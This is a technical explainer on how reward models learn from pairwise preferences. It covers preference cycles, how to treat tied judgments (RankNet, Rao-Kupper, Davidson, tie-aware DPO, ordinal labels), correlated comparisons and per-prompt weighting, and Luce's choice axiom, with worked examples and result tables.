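On the larger model, a plain score did as well as the general preference model. The best hybrid beat the plain score by 0.85 points, but its accuracy on mathematics fell from 64.5 to 60.1. Removing design features one at a time changed the average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so a gain of 0.85 is not much larger than the effect of minor design choices.

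Cycles may also have had nothing to do with the gain. The test is to pick the best response, which a single score can express. The cyclic part is fully separate from the ordinary ranking only if the vectors average to zero, and in the trained model that Huang and colleagues checked, the averages were about 0.13 and −0.51. They acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may have picked up some of the ordinary ranking.

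The results for trained policies are better. With preference models built on Gemma-2B, policies trained by self-play against a single-score model won 40.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. Policies won 42.1% with the general preference model and 46.8% with the hybrid. The hybrid relied mainly on scores, since its schedule gave the cyclic part no weight in the first round and 0.42 in the third, when the transitive part still had 1.58. LLM judges decided these comparisons, and the researchers noticed that policies trained with general preference models tend to write longer responses, though another of their tests corrects for length.

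### When a score is good enough

Ranking responses by a score misrepresents few preferences if cycles are rare. When the preferences among three responses form a cycle, even the best order gets exactly one pair wrong. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate of cycles in the AlpacaEval experiments was 8.5% of triples. At that rate, the best order for each instruction would contradict 2.8% of the judge's choices, and at 4% it would contradict 1.3%. Two experienced judges of web pages disagreed on about a quarter of their choices, so a developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from better judgments than from a model that can represent cycles.

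A score is more attractive in practice because a developer can compute it for a single response, use it with every standard training method, and store it to compare later with the score of a new response to the same prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive but still fits a Bradley-Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for them. Its pipeline looks for cycles and near-ties among similar prompts and responses, and corrects or down-weights the labels involved when they contradict a trusted reward model.

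Removing cyclic preferences is sensible if the cycles are errors. But if they arise because people weigh accuracy against warmth differently from pair to pair, removing them makes the data look cleaner by deleting evidence that a single score can't represent those preferences. The low average cycle rates also come mostly from comparisons between different chatbots. During training, a policy's responses are compared with each other and are close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most frequent when the competitors were close.

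A developer can distinguish real cycles from noise by repeating the same three comparisons many times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if choices are independent, a cycle among A, B and C is equally likely to run in either direction. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.692, each direction has an 11% chance. Cycles that run both ways about equally often are therefore no reason to abandon the score. But if nearly all of them run the same way, no single score can describe the judgments, and it is worth checking whether the cycle comes from one judge or from combining several who disagree.

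## Pairs judged equal

In some pairs, neither answer is better. Two answers about how long to boil an egg may both be correct and clear, and a judge who has to prefer one can only pick at random or find a reason that has little to do with their quality. Most datasets for reward models contain no ties, but the pairwise logistic loss can use them. "Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent", the 2005 paper that introduced RankNet, reports training with ties.

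### A target of one half

With a target of 0.5, RankNet's loss becomes

$$C=-\tfrac{1}{2}d+\log(1+e^{d})$$

The loss for a pair judged equal is lowest when the two scores are equal, and it grows by the same amount whichever item gets ahead. If A leads B by 2 points, the predicted probability that A is better is 0.88. The slope of the loss is then 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38, and a training step pulls the scores together. If the judge had to name a winner, the slope would be −0.12 for A and +0.88 for B. These average 0.38, so choosing the winner by coin toss has the same average effect as a tie. But any single toss either pushes the scores further apart or pulls them together more than twice as strongly as a tie would.

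Burges and colleagues tested this target on artificial data. Each item was a list of 50 random numbers, and a mixture of linear, quadratic and cubic terms determined its grade. About one pair in six had equal grades. They trained a two-layer network without these ties and then with them:

| Training items | Pairs without ties | Test pairs in the right order | Pairs with ties | Test pairs in the right order |
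|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,060 | 59.5% | 2,450 | 59.6% |
| 500 | 10,282 | 67.0% | 12,250 | 66.9% |
| 1,000 | 20,452 | 68.1% | 24,500 | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | 101,858 | 69.0% | 122,500 | 68.8% |

The paper calls these figures errors, but they appear to be accuracies, since they rise with more data and closely match its other results for the share of correct pairs. The ties changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because each item was also in dozens of pairs with a winner, and those pairs already roughly determined its score.

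Christiano and colleagues used the same target for human judgments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared two clips and chose the left one, the right one, "tie" or, if they didn't understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate, "can't tell". The team recorded a tie as a probability of one half for each clip and left out pairs marked "can't tell". In one task, a robot had to keep a pendulum upright. The instructions warned of many ties, when the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", when it was off the side of the screen.

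In some of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a program stood in for the judge and chose the clip with more points. It often reported ties in Atari games because neither clip contained any points. The researchers thought such ties still gave the reward model significant information, as long as they were not too common.

### How later datasets lost their ties

Ziegler and colleagues' judges picked the best of four texts, so a judge who liked two of them equally still had to choose. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges for Meta's Llama 3 rated each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". The developers merged the top two levels and discarded pairs with the lower two ratings. The Qwen2 team avoided creating close pairs by sampling several responses to a prompt and pairing the one that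 a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Skywork-VL Reward*, which describes a reward model for prompts that may include images. They treated "equal quality" as an ambiguous judgment and deleted those pairs, along with duplicates and other doubtful cases, which left about 200,000 pairs. They then trained a provisional reward model on the rest. Where it gave both responses in a pair nearly the same score, they had GPT-4o rewrite the chosen response. This made close comparisons easier, but it also meant that the chosen response more often came from GPT-4o, so a reward model could learn to favor GPT-4o's style as well as its quality.

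They say they deleted near-equal pairs because their loss teaches only a relative ranking, so these pairs would introduce ambiguity. Their loss does require a chosen and a rejected response, but RankNet's requires only a target probability, and a target of 0.5 clearly represents a tie.

Some developers have kept close pairs and softened their labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method that replaces the target of 1 with values such as 0.95 for the strongest preferences and 0.65 for the weakest. But *WildReward* (2026) still deletes unclear cases. It trains on users' reactions to single responses, graded from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, and leaves out neutral or ambiguous reactions.

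### Why search engines could drop them

RankNet's real training data had no ties because Burges and colleagues formed pairs only from pages with different grades. Two pages with a grade of 3 might differ slightly in quality, but the grades don't show which is better. Swapping them doesn't change NDCG, which is calculated from the grades. Users also lose almost nothing when two equally useful pages are swapped.

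The remaining pairs also kept pages with equal grades fairly close together. In the earlier example with ten graded pages, every page was still in at least five pairs with a winner, and both pages graded 5 had to rank above the same eight others.

A typical response in a reward-model dataset appears in only one comparison, so deleting a tie usually removes both responses from the data. The reward model may then score two equally good responses far apart, and no other comparison involving them can correct the gap. The gap also does more harm than it would in search. If two equally good responses are 3 points apart and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by about 20.

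### What happened when judges could say "equivalent"

Carterette and colleagues required judges to prefer one page in each pair. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) measured what changes when judges can also call the pages equivalent. They took 12 queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations whose trained judges had already graded the pages. For each query they chose 12 pages, four each from the grades non-relevant, relevant and highly relevant, and had online workers compare all 66 pairs. At least three workers judged each pair, and a weighted majority decided the result. The workers had to choose a page in one version of the task and could mark a tie in the other.

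| | Forced choice | "Equivalent" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments | 2,760 | 2,931 |
| Judgments of "equivalent" | Not possible | 39% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Transitive triples, overall | 96% | 75% |
| Transitive triples with no tie | 96% | 98% |
| Transitive triples with one tie | Not possible | 90% |
| Transitive triples with two or three ties | Not possible | 32% |
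| Average time to choose after reading | 1.8 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Average total time | 34.2 seconds | 32.4 seconds |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Adding the tie option roughly halved kappa. To find out why, Hui and Berberich merged answers and recalculated. Kappa was 0.247 when they counted every tie as a vote for the first page and 0.266 when they counted it as a vote for the second, so neither merge changed it much. But when they merged the two preferences and looked only at whether workers called a pair a tie, kappa fell to 0.073. The workers hardly agreed on how large a difference has to be before one page counts as better.

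They also didn't treat ties as transitive. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A should tie with C, but all three pairs were tied in only 32% of the triples with at least two ties. If 39% of pairs were tied at random, the figure would be about 18%.

Intransitive ties are a much weaker objection to single scores than a cycle of preferences is. Suppose three pages have qualities of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, and a worker notices only differences greater than 0.1. The middle page ties with both others, but the worker prefers the best page to the worst. One quality score per page and a threshold explain all three verdicts. A target probability of 0.5 for each tie does not fit these verdicts, because it implies that all three pages should have the same score.

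Judges can still produce cycles when they use rough ties to decide which quality to compare. Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer the hopping robot that moved further to the right, and to compare heights only if the two were "roughly tied". This rule can lead to the same cycle as the rule in the previous section of comparing accuracy first and warmth second.

Hui and Berberich conclude that allowing ties lowers the quality of crowdsourced judgments. In their own comparison with the TREC grades, however, the tie option removed most of the wrong answers, though it also lost some information. When TREC's judges had given one page a higher grade, workers who had to choose picked that page 81% of the time and the other 19% of the time. With the tie option, they picked the higher-graded page 62% of the time and the other 7%, and called 31% of the pairs equivalent, so 90% of the preferences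 they expressed were correct.

The 96% transitivity of the forced choices also does not prove that judges could tell similar pages apart. If they had chosen at random between pages with equal grades and followed the grades otherwise, cycles could have arisen only among three pages with the same grade. Only 12 of the 220 possible triples for each query are of this kind, and on average three of them would have been cycles, so about 99% of all triples would still have been transitive.

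### Four reasons for calling a tie

A judge may label two chatbot responses equal for several reasons, which the label doesn't distinguish. Both responses may be good, like two correct proofs of a theorem, or bad, like two answers that recommend a dangerous dose. The difference may be too small to notice. Or the judge may be unable to weigh their merits against each other, as when one is more accurate and the other is kinder.

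| Why there is no winner | What a forced choice teaches the reward model | What happens if the developer deletes the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both are good | To reward whatever broke the tie, such as length or tone | It may still reward a difference that doesn't matter |
| Both are bad | That one of the bad responses deserves a higher score | It gets no evidence about how they compare |
| The difference is too small to notice | Mostly noise, with a slight trace of any real difference | Little is lost if similar responses appear in other pairs |
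| The judge can't compare their merits | That this judge's last-minute choice reflects a real difference in quality | Other pairs decide which one scores higher |

A forced choice does the least harm when judges pick at random, because their errors cancel out over many pairs. If most judges break ties in favour of the longer answer, the errors add up and the model learns to reward length. But some forced choices contain useful information, such as the consistent preferences that NVIDIA's judges showed between equally rated responses.

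A target of 0.5 works for two good responses and for two that differ imperceptibly. It also keeps a reward model from favouring the more polite of two dangerous answers. But it gives two correct proofs the same label as two false ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it contains no information about whether both should be high or both low. Grading each response separately would provide that information.

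A value of 0.5 is misleading when a judge can't compare the merits of two answers. A small improvement to one answer, like the tidied sentence in the earlier example, should settle the choice if the two were exactly equal, but would hardly settle it if their merits can't be compared. A developer can therefore distinguish equality from incomparability by slightly improving one answer and checking whether the judge now prefers it, provided the improvement is large enough for the judge to notice.

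### Models that predict ties

Chen and colleagues describe the two best-known extensions of the Bradley-Terry model to include ties, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967 and Davidson in 1970.

Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive small differences. In their model, a judge prefers an item only if its perceived lead exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, and otherwise declares a tie. With strengths $p_i$ and $p_j$ and $\nu=e^{\alpha}$, the probabilities are

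$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+\nu p_j},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\nu^2-1)\,p_ip_j}{(p_i+\nu p_j)(p_j+\nu p_i)}$$

In terms of scores, the probability of a win is $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, a logistic curve shifted by the threshold $\alpha$. This model can reproduce ties that are not transitive. With $\nu=3$ and scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, a tie is the most likely verdict for each pair of neighbours, at 46%, but a win for the top item is the most likely verdict when it is compared with the bottom one, at 57%.

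Davidson started from a different requirement. If one item is four times as strong as another, it should win four times as often as it loses, however many ties there are. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which leads to

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j+\theta\sqrt{p_ip_j}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\theta\sqrt{p_ip_j}}{p_i+p_j+\theta\sqrt{p_ip_j}}$$

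The tie parameter $\theta$ is twice the parameter in Chen and colleagues' notation. For strengths of 4 and 1 and a tie parameter of 1, the square root of the product of the strengths is 2, and the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The stronger item wins with probability 4/7 = 0.571, the weaker one wins with probability 1/7 = 0.143, and they tie with probability 2/7 = 0.286.

A Rao-Kupper model with $\nu=2$ gives equally strong items the same chance of a tie as this Davidson model, one third. For strengths of 4 and 1, it predicts fewer ties. The true score gap is log 4, or 1.39, and the last two columns show the gap that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn from many such judgments:

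| How judges behave | Stronger wins | Weaker wins | Tie | Gap if ties are deleted | Gap if ties count as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, $\theta=1$ | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Rao-Kupper, $\nu=2$ | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 1.79 | 1.25 |

If judges behave as Davidson assumed, deleting ties leaves the estimated gap between the two items' scores correct and only wastes data. If judges instead declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls below a threshold, deleting ties makes the gap too wide, because the remaining judgments make the judges look more decisive than they were. Counting a tie as half a win for each item makes the gap too narrow in both cases. Neither method changes the order of the two items, so the choice matters mainly when a policy maximises the score.

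### Ties in direct preference optimisation

Chen and colleagues added both models to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the policy is to generate it than the reference policy is. The new versions widen the score gap as usual for pairs with a winner, and push it towards zero for ties. The team set the parameters so that equally strong responses would tie half the time.

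In the translation experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. In the summarization experiments, the team first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pairs with the smallest score gaps, 15.3% of the data, as ties.

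Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the policies worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. With the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions, the policies did about as well as ordinary DPO without ties and stayed closer to the reference policy. The team also used the Rao-Kupper formula to sort new Chinese-to-English translation pairs into clear pairs and ties:

| Training method, with $\beta=0.1$ | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified | Typical spread of score gaps on ties |
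|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The last column is evidence that deleting ties can make a model overconfident. The policy trained only on clear pairs often put gaps of more than 10 points between translations of nearly equal quality. A 10-point gap means the model assigns a probability above 99.99% to one translation being better.

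When Chen and colleagues gave tied pairs to ordinary DPO, they labelled the translation with the slightly higher metric score as the winner. They did not try RankNet's simpler solution, a target probability of 0.5. Their results therefore show that modelling ties works better than forcing a choice, but not that it works better than RankNet's solution.

### Ties and finer labels in reward models

Liu and colleagues tested the simpler solution on reward models. They call judgments with more than two levels ordinal feedback. Each level gets a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and that number is the target in the usual loss. They assume only that the labels for a pair average to the share of people who would prefer the first response. If that share is 0.8, for example, judges with three options could answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5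 = 0.8. Under this assumption, the loss has the same expected value with any set of levels, but finer labels are less noisy. Liu and colleagues prove that using finer labels instead of win-or-lose labels can't worsen a standard bound on overfitting.

They then trained reward models on two small language models, with a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated judge:

| Labels | RewardBench accuracy, Llama (1 billion parameters) | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
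|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The judge's exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie label. Finer labels raised accuracy by at most about half a point on data similar to the training set.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and changed the share of ties:

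| Share of ties | Llama, similar data | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar data | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

A model trained only on ties can do no better than give every response the same score, so it learns no order. Smaller shares of ties helped on similar data, but results on RewardBench rose and fell without a clear pattern. Accuracy did not fall much even when 75% of the pairs were ties, although each added tie replaced a pair with a winner.

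Ties had a much larger effect on the models' confidence. Liu and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy loss between the models' predictions and the judge's probabilities. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69. Gemma's loss fell from 6.48 when it was trained without ties to 0.60 when a quarter of the training pairs were ties, and Llama's fell from 1.04 to 0.33. The models trained without ties usually got the order right, but the gaps between their scores were far too wide.

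The simulated labels in the first experiment meet the averaging requirement by design, but human labels may not. Hui and Berberich's workers had very different ideas of what counts as a tie. Liu and colleagues suggest telling judges that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. That would give all judges the same definition, though few could estimate that percentage accurately.

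Liu and colleagues consider the Rao-Kupper model unnecessary because reward models don't have to predict ties. They also object that its threshold needs tuning and that more levels of preference would need more thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this tuning by learning the thresholds along with the scores. Their model divides score gaps into zones such as "slightly better" and "about equal". If the only zones are win, tie and loss, with thresholds at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, it is exactly the Rao-Kupper model.

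They trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on each of two datasets with seven levels of preference. The other methods in the comparison were the margin and scaled losses described earlier and soft labels with fixed targets. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, the same in both directions | 78.5% | 63.8% |
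| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

Results varied considerably around the average, with learned thresholds beating all three alternatives in seven of the 12 comparisons and losing to at least one in the other five. Afsharrad and colleagues also report 35% fewer mistakes on RewardBench than with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss in one setup. The average score gap on those mistakes fell from 3.83 to 0.50 points. Part of that drop may only reflect a smaller scale, since their method penalises large thresholds and so discourages large scores. On held-out data, the model predicted the exact strength of preference in 29.7% of cases and came within one level in 72.5%.

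None of these methods distinguishes two good responses from two bad ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does so by predicting a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 rather than a single score. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. Extra labels mark each response as good, normal or bad, and training moves good responses towards ratings of 7 to 9 and bad ones towards 1 to 3.

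On the same 32-billion-parameter language model, switching from this method's basic loss to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The quality labels had mixed effects on general tests, where an AI produced most of the labels and people made only simple corrections. They helped more on a role-playing test with finer human labels, where the overall score rose from 68.1 to 70.2, compared with 66.3 for a Bradley-Terry model. Each training pair must still have a winner, even when both responses are good.

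## Treating comparisons as independent

The loss for a dataset is a sum over its pairs, which makes sense if every comparison is separate evidence. But two comparisons are hardly separate when the same judge read the same response for both. Pairwise ranking also assumes independence in two other senses. It assumes that a judge would prefer A to B just as often with a third answer on the screen, and that an item is worth the same to the user whatever appears beside it.

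### One wrong grade can spoil nine pairs

The average document in RankNet's training data was in 18 pairs. In the earlier example, ten pages had two grades of 5, three of 3 and five of 1. Suppose a judge mistakenly gives a 5 to one of the pages that deserves a 1. The mistake changes all nine pairs that contain the page. It now beats three pages it should lose to and four it should tie with, and it ties with the two best pages instead of losing to them. *Neural ranking models for document retrieval* (2021), a survey, gives this as a reason that pairwise training is more sensitive to noisy grades than training on single documents.

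If different people had judged those pairs separately, their mistakes would partly cancel out. Here the seven pairs that the page wins all push its score up. A standard formula estimates how many separate observations a group of $n$ related ones is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two observations in the group. The group counts as $n$ independent observations when $\rho$ is 0 and as only one when $\rho$ is 1.

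If the Bradley-Terry model is right and judges' errors average out over many queries, the fitted scores still approach the correct values when pairs are correlated. But a developer who measures the evidence by the number of pairs will overestimate it, and a flexible model can memorise the quirks of items that appear in many pairs.

### Queries with too many pairs

Search researchers worried more about a related problem. When the training loss is a plain sum over pairs, a query's influence grows with its number of pairs. Suppose two queries have 150 graded pages each. One has 20 definitely relevant pages, 20 partly relevant ones and 110 irrelevant ones, which makes 4,800 pairs of pages with different grades. The other has one relevant page and 149 irrelevant ones, which makes 149 pairs. The first query has about 32 times as much influence on the ranker.

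Liu (2009), in a survey of learning to rank, reports that the number of pairs per query can vary widely in practice, even when queries have similar numbers of documents. The loss then no longer matches measures such as NDCG, which researchers calculate for each query and then average across queries. Qin, Liu and Li make the same objection in *Query-level loss functions for information retrieval*, where they argue that lowering a loss defined on documents or pairs does not necessarily improve the rankings users see.

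Cao, Xu and colleagues (2006), in *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval*, corrected the imbalance by multiplying the loss of each pair by a weight for its query:

$$\mu_q=\frac{\max_j m_j}{m_q}$$

Here $m_q$ is the number of pairs for query $q$, and the numerator is the largest number of pairs for any query. In the example, each pair from the first query has a weight of 1 and each pair from the second has a weight of 32.2, so both queries have a total weight of 4,800. Cao and colleagues also gave more weight to mistakes that would do more damage at the top of the list.

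Cao and colleagues tested the weights on OHSUMED, a medical collection with 106 queries and 16,140 graded query-document pairs. They trained an unweighted ranker on just two of the queries, and it came out close to one trained only on the query with the larger number of relevant documents. Weighting by query improved the rankings on the full collection, but it made little difference on data from a commercial search engine with 2,198 queries. They point out that most of those queries had fewer than 100 pairs, so the imbalance was mild. The benefit therefore depends on how unevenly the pairs are spread over queries.

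Burges and colleagues noted that RankNet's loss could include a weight for each pair. But weights only change how much each query counts, so 4,800 related pairs still aren't 4,800 independent observations. Lan, Liu and colleagues argue that the key to analysing how well a ranker generalises is to do it at the query level. A ranker has to work for new queries, and thousands of pairs from one old query provide little information about them.

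### Nine responses make 36 pairs

This problem arose for reward models when judges began to rank several responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes judges ranking between four and nine responses to each prompt, which was faster than collecting pairs one at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,000 training prompts could therefore supply from 198,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

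Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, but these contain much less information than 36 separate choices. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and about 18.5 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of those orders. The rest follow from transitivity, so once the judge has put A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no information.

The InstructGPT team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. When a prompt had nine responses, each response appeared in eight pairs, and shuffling spread these over eight separate training steps, so a single pass was much like training on the same text eight times.

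The team then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element and averaged their losses:

$$L_x=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(y_c,y_r)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The sum runs over all $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ pairs for prompt $x$. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. Training also took less compute, because the model could process each response once and use its score in every pair. Lambert adds that without the division, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss, the same imbalance that search researchers had corrected.

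The change removed the repeated updates and evened out the weights at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Averaging also isn't the only sensible choice of weights. Suppose the average correlation between pairs from one prompt is 0.1:

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Equivalent number of separate pairs | Weight if every pair counts equally | Weight if every prompt counts equally |
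|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 36 | 8.0 | 6 | 1 |

The weights are relative to a prompt with four responses. If the average correlation between comparisons is 0.1, a prompt with nine responses contains twice as much information as one with four, so a weight of 6 is too high and a weight of 1 is a little low. The 0.1 is only an illustration, but a modest correlation between pairs that share a response is enough to produce it. Each of the 36 pairs from nine responses shares a response with 14 of the other 35. If its correlation is 0.25 with each of those 14 and zero with the remaining 21, the average is 0.1.

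Related pairs can also make a test too easy. If a developer splits the 36 pairs at random, the same responses end up in both the training set and the test set, and a model can get a test pair right by memorizing how each response did in training. The InstructGPT team assigned all of each user's prompts to a single split, which also kept each prompt's pairs together, and took at most 200 prompts per user.

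### When a third answer changes the choice

A judge who ranks nine responses at once compares each pair while seeing the other seven. Splitting the ranking into pairs is harmless only if those seven didn't affect how the judge ordered the pair. Luce's choice axiom (1959) states this assumption for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. It says that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often criticise such axioms as too restrictive but keep using them because they make the mathematics manageable.

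In the best-known counterexample, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The city then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Under the axiom, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely, and since the two buses are interchangeable, the commuter must choose each of the three options a third of the time. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

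Ziegler and colleagues faced a similar situation, because their judges picked the best of four texts from the same policy, which are often alike. Suppose three of the four are near copies and the fourth, B, is different but equally good. A judge who first decides which kind of text is better will pick B half the time and each copy one time in six. The Luce-Shepard loss fits these choices with odds of three to one for B over each copy, which puts B's score 1.1 points higher. But B would win only half the time in a direct comparison with any one of the copies, so it scores higher only because its kind of text is rarer among the four.

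Fang and colleagues explain that choices follow the Luce rule if the judge picks the most appealing option, each option's appeal is its score plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The axiom goes wrong here because near copies don't have independent errors. A judge who happens to dislike the tone of one copy will dislike the other two as well.

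The number of options affects the result even when the judge never makes a mistake. For their final tests, Ziegler and colleagues compared two policies by showing judges either one text from each or two from each. Suppose one policy always writes the same decent text, while the other writes a better one half the time and a worse one the other half. Each policy wins half the comparisons when the judge sees one text from each. When the judge sees two from each, the second policy wins 75% of the time, because that is how often at least one of its two texts is the better one.

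Shoppers sometimes violate the axiom in another way, which marketing researchers call the decoy effect. When they are choosing between A and B, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, can make A more popular. Similarly, a judge choosing between an accurate answer and a warm one might be more likely to pick the accurate one if a slightly worse version of it is also shown.

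The evidence about documents and responses is less direct and mostly concerns absolute labels, such as the "poor" grades for fairly relevant pages in Microsoft's data and the drifting ratings from Ziegler and colleagues' judges. In both cases, judges seem to have adjusted their standard to the surrounding material. A direct choice between two responses cancels a shift that affects both equally, but it doesn't cancel a decoy effect, which helps one response more than the other.

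Neither observation shows how often a third response changes a preference between two others. Researchers could measure this by showing some judges only the pair and others the same pair with a third response. With 1,000 judgments of each kind, they could barely detect a drop from 60% to 55% in the share preferring one response of the pair. In the usual dataset, judges see only two responses at a time, so the problem doesn't arise within a comparison, but it can when they rank four to nine responses together.

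### A second copy of the same page

Even if other options don't affect judges' preferences, they may affect an item's value to the user. The clearest case is duplicate search results, which were already a problem for the probability ranking principle. A ranker that scores each page alone will give both copies of a page high scores and put them next to each other.

Search engines can correct this when they assemble the list. Maximal marginal relevance, a rule from the late 1990s, picks one page at a time and subtracts a penalty for resembling pages already on the list. The next page is the one with the highest value of

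$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(p)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(p,s)$$

where $\text{rel}(p)$ is the relevance of page $p$, $S$ is the set of pages already chosen, $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two pages are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose the top page has a relevance of 0.90, a near copy has 0.88 and a different page has 0.60. The similarity to the top page is 0.95 for the copy and 0.20 for the different page. With $\lambda=0.7$, the copy gets 0.616 − 0.285 = 0.331 and the different page gets 0.420 − 0.060 = 0.360, so the different page takes second place.

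Other diversification methods try to cover the possible meanings of a query, such as both senses of "jaguar", instead of penalising similar text. Both approaches can leave the ranker unchanged, using its scores as input and handling the connections between pages in a later step.

The independence assumption fits an assistant better than a search engine, because the user usually reads only one response. If someone asks for ten cat names, all ten are in the same response, so a reward model can lower the score when three are almost identical.

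Treating comparisons as independent works less well when the same person keeps coming back. Someone who asks for a joke every morning may get the same good joke each time. Each response deserves a high score on its own, but a reward model that scores one prompt and one response at a time cannot penalise the repetition unless the prompt includes the earlier jokes. An application that shows several drafts side by side has the same redundancy problem as a search engine and could use the same remedy.

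### The choice of pairs changes the scores

If the Bradley-Terry model is right, a developer's poor choice of pairs slows learning, but with enough data the reward model still learns the correct probabilities for the kinds of pairs it has seen. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the scores the reward model learns also depend on which pairs the developer collects.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved this by rewriting the loss. In simplified notation, for one prompt,

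$$L=\text{constant}+\sum_{\{A,B\}} w_{AB}\,D_{KL}\big(P_{AB}\,\|\,\hat P_{AB}\big)$$

where $P_{AB}$ is the true probability that judges prefer A to B, $\hat P_{AB}$ is the model's prediction, and $D_{KL}$ measures the gap between them. The weight $w_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons that involve this pair. When no set of scores can match every probability, training sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs to do better on common ones.

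The three poems from the section on transitivity show how large the effect can be. Judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds, so A's true chance against C is 33%. The scores depend on how often judges compare each pair:

| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, C–A | Highest score | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | All equal | 50% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | A | 68% |
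| 50%, 50%, none | A | 80% |
| None, 50%, 50% | B | 33% |

The judges' preferences are the same in every row, but leaving out one pair is enough to decide which poem comes first. In the third and fourth rows, the scores also fit the remaining data perfectly, so the training results would show no sign of a problem.

The effect can occur without a cycle. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red ranks first when every pair is compared equally often. If nobody compares red with green, blue ranks first, because red no longer has the five wins over green that had put it ahead.

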